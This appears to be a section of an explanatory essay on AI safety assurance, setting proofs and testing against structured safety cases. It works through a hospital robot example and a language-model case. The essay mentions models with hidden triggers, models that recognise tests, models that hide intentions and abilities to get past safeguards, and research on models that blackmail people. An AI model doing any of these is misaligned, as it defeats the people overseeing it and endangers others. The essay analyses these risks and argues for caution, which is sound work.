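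In 2012, one of Wang's readers similarly warned that testing a self-improving AI might amount to releasing it, whatever the programmers intended. The reader argued that after a thousand failed experiments, the safety procedures would seem unnecessary and somebody would turn off the firewall to look at Facebook. Experiments on a dangerous system need their own assumption about the environment, that nothing gets out, and whether it holds depends on people as well as machines.

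### Putting the evidence together

Engineers in other fields rarely have to choose between proof and testing. They can write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The evidence can include both proofs and test results, and the safety case should also state the assumptions under which this evidence applies to the real world. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for advanced AI.

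For the hospital robot, the main claim might be that it will not seriously injure anybody during six months on one ward. The case could support this with a proof that the program never commands a speed above 1 meter per second, tests showing that the motors follow its commands, and measurements of how often the sensors miss a person. It would also include the assumption that nobody on the ward moves faster than 2 meters per second. A soft bumper would reduce the harm if the sensors failed, and a nurse would have the authority to stop the robot.

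Writing this down lets other people challenge it. A reviewer might ask whether anybody has tested the sensors on a patient lying on the floor. If the hospital moves the robot to a children's ward, the proof is still valid and the old test results are still accurate, but the assumption about speed is now false. The safety case should then lapse until somebody fixes it. A safety case can also specify what the staff must watch for and who has to act, which neither a theorem nor a test score does.

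A safety case for a language model would be harder to write. The makers might argue that the model can't do a certain kind of damage, that it wouldn't choose to, and that other safeguards would stop it if it tried. Evidence that it wouldn't choose to comes mostly from its education and its behavior in tests, so the makers would have to consider whether it has hidden triggers or can recognize tests. The three arguments might also fail together, because a model that hides its intentions might also hide its abilities and use them to get past the safeguards.

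A safety case also can't list an assumption that nobody has noticed. Reviewers can add up the chances that each listed assumption is false to get an upper limit on the risk from those assumptions. But a missing assumption adds nothing to the total, so a careless case with five assumptions can look safer than a thorough one with fifty. The people who write the case usually want to use the system, which is a good reason to have somebody else look for missing assumptions.

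### Optimism or a different kind of caution?

Wang and Goertzel were right that some of the necessary knowledge could come only from working with real systems. Nobody proved in advance that training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis, or that practice giving advice would make a model less likely to blackmail people. The teaching methods that now work best came from repeated trials. Muehlhauser wanted safety "figured out as much as we can" before anyone built an AGI, but that would have been hard to do without some experiments of this kind.

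But the researchers who made GPT-4o misaligned could stop the experiment and publish the results. If a much more powerful system learned a bad lesson that no test revealed, its developers might not get a second attempt. The impossibility of proof doesn't make such a failure less likely.

If assurance has to come from experience, that is also a reason to go slowly, because assurance can't accumulate faster than experience does. Wang didn't acknowledge this when he said that nobody had grounds to ask other researchers to slow down. To be 95 percent confident that a system causes a disaster less than once in a million uses, its makers need about three million uses without a disaster, under conditions like those it will meet later. New training or a large increase in the system's abilities makes part of that record obsolete. A developer who releases a much stronger system every few months may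 therefore never have a long record for the system in use.

Developers who rely on education and testing can switch on a powerful AI earlier than those who wait for a proof, but they have to begin with systems that can do little harm, keep watching them, and give them more power only as the evidence improves. Goertzel's plan allowed for this by including a pause among the possible next steps. That option is useful only if people are willing to pause when the experiments go badly, even if they can't prove that the next system would be dangerous.
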